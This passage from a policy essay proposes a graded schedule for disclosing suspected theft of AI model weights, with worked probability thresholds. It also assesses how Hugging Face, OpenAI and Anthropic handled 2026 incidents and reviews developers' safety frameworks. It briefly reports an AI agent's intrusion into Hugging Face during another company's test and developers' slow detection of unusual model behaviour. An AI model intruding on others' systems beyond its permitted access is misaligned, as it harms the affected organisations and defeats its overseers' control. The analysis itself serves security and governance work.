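Hugging Face gave the best notice. It published three days after cutting off the intruder, said what it didn't know, and recommended that users replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts. Like FireEye's countermeasures, these precautions took so little effort that they were worth taking even if the risk was low. Hugging Face also didn't need to know who was responsible before giving notice. It had reported a crime by an unknown attacker, and its account remained useful when the intrusion turned out to come from another company's test.

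OpenAI gave a reasonable explanation for holding back its full account. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report when it finished. AI executives wanted more detail immediately, and Fortune (2026) later contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page reconstruction with OpenAI's seven-bullet update. OpenAI published its full report 36 days after its first statement, which is not long for such a complicated investigation.

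But OpenAI didn't need to finish the review to say when it had noticed the problem. In July it said only that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the alert on 19 July, but readers could easily have thought OpenAI caught the attack while it was happening. When Reuters reported that OpenAI had taken days to make the connection, the company said the report had "several inaccuracies" without identifying them, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. In its August report, OpenAI confirmed that it made the connection a week after the intrusion ended and conceded that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. The title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) sums up the criticism that followed.

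OpenAI nevertheless disclosed far more than the law clearly required, since state reporting rules arguably did not cover the incident. Anthropic disclosed the least of the three. It may have had good reasons to keep its detection methods and the contractor's name secret, but it could have withheld both and still published a short account of what the outsiders had done with the model.

### Suspected thefts since July

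As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have announced even a suspected theft of its own model's weights. The October breach at Fireworks is still the closest public case. The September government warning about six Chinese companies concerned distillation rather than weight theft.

On 1 October, the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN reported that Representative Ro Khanna had written to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI asking for all their data on known hostile attempts to obtain model weights and for details of their security measures. The report describes direct theft of complete weights as still fairly rare. The companies' answers may cover attempts that the public does not know of. If they include unresolved cases, they could provide the first real figures on how often a developer suspects a theft but cannot confirm it.

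## A schedule of graded notices for a suspected theft

Anthropic, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had to decide whom to tell while still investigating. A developer could make most of these decisions in advance by writing a schedule of which evidence triggers which notice. The leading developers' published safety frameworks offer little help with this.

### What developers have promised

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to determining whether the law requires it to report an incident and whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". If the incident is reportable, OpenAI will inform the appropriate authorities by the legal deadline. xAI (2026) also promises to give authorities its incident report when the law requires one.

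These promises add little to the law. The three American state laws cover stolen weights only after someone has died or been injured, so neither promise would lead to a state report in the example incident. OpenAI also uses its framework to comply with the EU Code, which would require a report within five days of becoming aware of a theft. xAI (2025) went slightly further in an earlier version of its framework, where it wrote that it "may notify and cooperate with relevant law enforcement agencies" about an imminent threat of serious harm, but it left that step out of the corresponding list in June 2026.

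Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* mentions "reporting critical incidents as appropriate" but doesn't specify who receives the reports or how strong the evidence must be. The main sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contain no promise to tell anyone about a suspected theft. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers how it protects weights and responds to safety incidents, according to its summary of its commitments.

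Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google aims to inform governments when a model's capabilities pose a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety, whether or not anyone has stolen the model. Google also argues that models able to greatly assist cyberattacks probably don't need the highest levels of security, partly because defenders could adapt after a theft. But defenders can adapt only if they know about the theft, and Google makes no specific promise to tell them.

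None of these commitments specifies how probable a theft must be before the company tells anyone, or mentions warning software vendors, infrastructure operators or DNA synthesis firms. In other safety work, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. It could apply the same reasoning to thefts. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was rewriting another of its safety documents, the Preparedness Framework.

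In a framework for legislation, Anthropic (2026) goes further than the promises in its scaling policy and recommends that developers report any exfiltration of weights within 15 days of reasonably believing it happened, even if no one has been hurt. The reports would go to a government agency, which would share them with other federal agencies and national laboratories. If the developer in the example first reasonably believed its weights had been stolen on day 4, the report would be due on day 19, when it would have no benefit at the rate of decline assumed earlier. Anthropic also wants a channel for developers to tell each other about distillation attacks, but it does not propose one for stolen weights.

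Such a channel may already exist. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an information-sharing agreement at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that covers threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models. It is unclear how companies use it. Anthropic notes that the Forum announced plans in 2026 to share information with some non-member organisations. This could become a route for limited notices.

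The EU's NIS2 directive and Arnold and Llerena's proposal both provide for a short report first and a fuller one later. These stages depend on time and detail. A schedule for suspected thefts also needs stages that depend on the strength of the evidence.

### The schedule

The illustrative schedule below uses the costs, benefits and likelihood ratios from the example incident. "Traces" are the three kinds of evidence that followed the stolen login: missing logs, abnormal outbound traffic and unexplained file packaging.

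| | Government report | Limited notice | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An intruder reaches the system that stores the weights | The same, plus any one trace | The same, plus all three traces with no likely shared cause, or proof of theft |
| Threshold | 0.5% | 10% | 67% |
| Longest wait for a decisive check | Under a day at 5% | 12.7 days at 14%, 3.2 days at 39% | 3.2 days at 76% |
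| Recipients | A national agency that can investigate | About 40 vendors, operators, DNA synthesis firms and cloud companies, chosen beforehand | Everyone |
| Contents | What happened, which model is at risk, which records are missing | Outline of the evidence, what the model can do, a task for each kind of recipient | What happened, what the model can do, precautions for ordinary organisations |
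| Likelihood and confidence | A range, with the reasons for low confidence | Chances in ten and a range, then a separate sentence on confidence | One figure, then a plain sentence on how good the evidence is |
| Next update | Within 72 hours, then weekly | Within two days, then on a date given in each update | Within three days, then on a date given in each update |
| Withdrawal | When records show that the weights did not leave | On the same evidence, sent to every recipient | On the same evidence, with as much publicity as the warning |

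The triggers are events because people can argue about a probability for days but can quickly establish whether 30 hours of logs are missing. If the probability of theft starts at 5%, one trace raises it to 14%, 17% or 21%, depending on the trace. Any of these is enough for a limited notice. Two traces raise it to between 39% and 51%, which is too low for a public notice. All three raise it to 76%, but only to 61% if the missing logs and the traffic may share an innocent cause, so the trigger for the public notice makes an exception for that case.

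A fixed list of events will miss some cases. An insider may use his own login, or a stranger may offer the weights for sale before anyone notices an intrusion. The developer should therefore also send a notice whenever its estimate passes the threshold, even if no listed event has occurred.

### The example, day by day

On day 1 the probability of theft is 5%, and the developer sends its report to the government. The report describes the intrusion as confirmed and the theft as unconfirmed, so it will still be accurate if the intruder never accessed the weights.

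On day 2 the missing logs raise the probability to 14%. The developer prepares the limited notice, chooses the recipients and has its lawyers approve the text. It doesn't send the notice yet, because analysts are searching the network's traffic records and expect to finish on day 4. If they find that the data sent out of the network was too small to contain a copy of the weights, that would rule out the theft. The wait is well within the 12.7-day limit, and the developer could still wait two days if the search had only a one in four chance of settling the question.

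On day 4 the analysts find the abnormal traffic, and the probability rises to 39%. The next decisive check is to learn from the cloud provider who owns the account that received the data. The provider expects to answer on day 9. That is five days away, longer than the limit, which is now 3.2 days, so the developer sends the limited notice that evening. It can do this only because the text is ready.

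On day 6 the file packaging raises the probability of theft to 76%, and the developer sends recipients the update it promised. That is above the 67% threshold for a public notice, but the provider's answer is now only three days away. Suppose the public notice also loses $10 million of its benefit with each day of delay. Publishing now has an expected net value of $14 million, and waiting for the answer has one of $15 million. The difference is tiny, but the team also hasn't ruled out that the faulty software update caused both the gap in the logs and the traffic, so it waits. It plans to publish on the evening of day 9 if the provider still hasn't answered.

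If the provider reports that the account belongs to a stranger, theft is almost certain. The developer tells the agency and the 40 recipients immediately and publishes its notice the same day.

### Withdrawing the warning

Suppose instead that the account turns out to be the developer's own backup account. That would explain the traffic, but it wouldn't justify withdrawing the warning at once, because the other two traces, the missing logs and the file packaging, still imply a 44% probability of theft.

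Over the next two days, engineers find that the faulty update stopped both the logging and the nightly backup. When they restart the backup on a test machine, it packages large files in the same way. All three traces now have an innocent explanation, and the probability is back to 5%. It stays above zero because someone did use a stolen credential to reach the storage system.

To go lower, the team needs evidence that the weights did not leave. It checks the traffic records for the whole time the intruder had access and finds that, apart from the backup, far less data left than a usable copy would take up. If that finding is 50 times more probable without a theft than with one, the probability falls to about 0.1%. This is below even the threshold for the government report. On day 11 the developer writes to the recipients:

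> We are withdrawing our day 4 warning about a suspected theft of model weights. The data that left our network went to our own backup account, and the provider's records show that nobody else has opened it. A faulty update had stopped our logging and backups, and the restarted backup explains both the traffic and the packaged files. Our traffic records show no other transfer large enough to contain the weights. We now put the chance of theft at about one in a thousand, and our confidence is high because the traffic records cover the whole intrusion. You can stop any extra monitoring, but we ask you to keep the fixes you have made. An intruder did use a stolen credential, and we will tell you by day 30 what we have learned about how that happened.

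The false alarm cost the recipients up to $16 million in staff time, though some will have found real flaws in their software. The developer avoided the $100 million cost of a public notice by waiting for the provider. The explanation also matters for the next warning, because recipients who can see why the developer was worried on day 4 are less likely to conclude that it should never have warned them.

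Many cases will end without a clear answer. If the probability falls below 10% but nobody can show that the weights were not stolen, the developer should tell recipients to scale back their work and call the case unresolved. It should do the same if the investigation stalls and recipients have nothing useful left to do. The developer should use the word "withdrawn" only when it has good evidence that no theft occurred. Vendors who know that a case is unresolved can also contact the developer if they see a strange attack six months later.

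### A developer that would rather not know

The developer has the most to gain from understating the evidence when a public notice is at stake, because it would bear $80 million of the cost. A slight understatement would be enough to avoid the notice. On day 6, the team assumes that unexplained packaging turns up in 10% of intrusions where nobody takes the weights. If someone argued for 17%, the probability of theft would fall from 76% to 65%, just below the threshold. The developer would find it much harder to defend avoiding the limited notice on day 4, because it would have to reduce the combined likelihood ratio of the logs and traffic from 12 to about 2.

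Fixing the triggers in advance makes this kind of argument less useful, especially if the developer has agreed on them with an agency. The limited notice then depends on whether the logs have a gap, even if the team thinks the gap is innocent. Counting missing logs as a trace also stops a developer from avoiding a warning by keeping poor records.

Triggers don't help if the developer never notices the intrusion. After the AI incidents of summer 2026, the security expert Katie Moussouris told Fortune (2026) that she was "taken aback" by how long Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken to detect unusual behaviour by their models, and surprised that they had not been monitoring the models in real time. Even when a company does find something, outsiders may not hear about it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, notes that OpenAI has previously declined to share security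 incidents.

An agency could check whether a developer is watching for theft by staging one. Anthropic's proposed law would require regular penetration tests, in which friendly hackers try to break in, and developers would have to tell the agency what kinds of weakness the tests found. The testers could copy a large dummy file from the weight storage and see on which day, if ever, the developer would have sent each notice. Better records would also help, and Anthropic's scaling policy includes collecting and keeping logs of all critical development work among its measures for models that can automate AI research.

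### When investigators disagree

Honest investigators may also reach very different estimates of the probability of theft. On day 4, colleagues who started with estimates of 1%, 5% and 20% would all put the probability above 10%, so their disagreement is no reason to withhold the limited notice. On day 6, their estimates average 69%, barely above the threshold for a public notice, and including one more sceptical colleague would bring the average below it.

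An outside forensic firm could help with the public notice. It should make its own estimate before it sees the developer's, and look especially for a shared cause that the developer's engineers have missed. But a firm that depends on the developer for future work may learn to give the answers the developer wants. Anthropic's proposed law addresses a similar problem, "evaluator shopping" among the organisations that assess AI models, by letting agencies rate the evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random. Agencies could do the same with forensic firms if the contracts and security clearances were in place before any incident.

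The review also has to be quick. Anthropic gives the outside reviewers of its risk reports 30 days to comment, but a limited notice would lose all its benefit if it were delayed by 20 days. At a 39% probability of theft, each day of delay costs $3.9 million on average, and a second opinion rarely settles whether a theft happened. The limited notice should therefore go out while the review is under way, and only the public notice should wait for the review, for three days at most.

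### Leaks

If each of the 40 organisations has a 1% chance of leaking the limited notice, there is a 33% chance that at least one will. A leak would cost as much as a public notice, $100 million, mostly to the developer, and would come before the evidence justifies going public. Including that risk raises the threshold for the limited notice from 10% to about 21%. The developer would still send it on day 4, when the probability of theft is 39%, but on day 2 it would have another reason to wait. It could also warn the few most exposed vendors first and the rest later.

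A leak of the limited notice causes most of the cost of going public, so an official statement afterwards adds little to it. Suppose the statement would add $10 million and, if the theft is real, avert $100 million of harm by giving people the instructions that the leaked version lacked. The threshold for publishing is then a 10% probability of theft, so at 39% the developer should publish that day. To be ready, it should draft the public statement at the same time as the limited notice. If it refuses to comment, readers will have only the leaked version, which may leave out the probability.

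### Advice for each recipient

A warning that only tells people to be vigilant has drawbacks but few benefits. The developer can avoid this by adding recipients to the list only if it can name something for them to do that week. It could ask a software vendor to check the components that the model attacked most successfully in tests. A hospital could install overdue fixes and take remote management pages off the internet, and a DNA synthesis firm could review recent orders from new customers. A cloud company could search its storage for files matching the weights.

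The rule would also shorten the list of recipients. If ten of the 40 had nothing useful to do, removing them would save $4 million without reducing the benefit, and the threshold for the limited notice would fall from 10% to 8%. The developer should write the advice before any incident and show it to a few recipients, who may point out steps they can't take.

### Protection for honest mistakes

A developer that warns early may fear that the warning will be used against it in a lawsuit. Moran's bill would protect reports to the government. A limited notice needs similar protection, because it requires the developer to tell private companies that its logs are missing and that it may have lost a dangerous model. The protection could cover any notice that follows a schedule agreed in advance, unless the developer knew the notice was false. The developer should still be liable for careless security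 that others can prove without using the notice.

Developers would need a legal duty to send the limited notice as well as legal protection for sending it. A developer that counted only its own costs and benefits would not send the notice until the probability of theft reached 80%. If legal protection cut its cost from $4 million to $1 million, it would still wait until 20%, twice the threshold that is best for everyone. With a public notice, much of the developer's loss comes from customers and investors leaving, which no law can prevent. If the developer refused to issue that notice, an agency that had the government report could issue it instead.

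### The case for waiting for confirmation

A sceptic could object that the schedule rests on an invented starting probability. Intruders often steal credentials, but no frontier developer appears to have confirmed the theft of its own model's weights. Perhaps only one in 1,000 intrusions like the one on day 1 ends in such a theft. The same evidence would then raise the probability to only 1.2% on day 4 and 5.7% on day 6. The limited notice would never be justified, and the calculations would have put falsely precise figures on a fear.

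The sceptic could add that defenders can do little about a stolen model. Nobody can patch a flaw that nobody has found, and hospitals should be installing overdue fixes anyway. If a limited notice would avert only $30 million of harm, its threshold is 67%. The costs are certain. Suppose ten developers each had one intrusion a month that reached their weight storage, and one in ten of these left a further trace. The same vendors would receive about 12 notices a year, at a total cost of $240 million, and if all were false the vendors would soon stop reading them. Early accounts of intrusions are also often wrong, as Microsoft's was about its stolen key. Waiting a day would still let the developer warn people, whereas they couldn't recover a week spent on a false alarm.

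This is a very good argument against early public notices, for which the schedule already requires strong evidence, and a good one against limited notices that come without useful advice. But it depends on the theft eventually being confirmed, and if the thief keeps quiet, the first proof may be an attack. The sceptic's low starting figure has the same weakness, because thefts that nobody can confirm are missing from the public record.

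Even the sceptic should want the government report. With a 1.2% chance of theft on day 4 and three days of the report's benefit already lost, it would avert about $0.8 million of harm on average and cost $0.5 million. An agency that received such reports from every developer could follow each case and count how many were thefts. Developers could then replace the guessed 5% with a better estimate. If that estimate were closer to one in 1,000, they should require much more evidence than a single trace before sending the limited notice.
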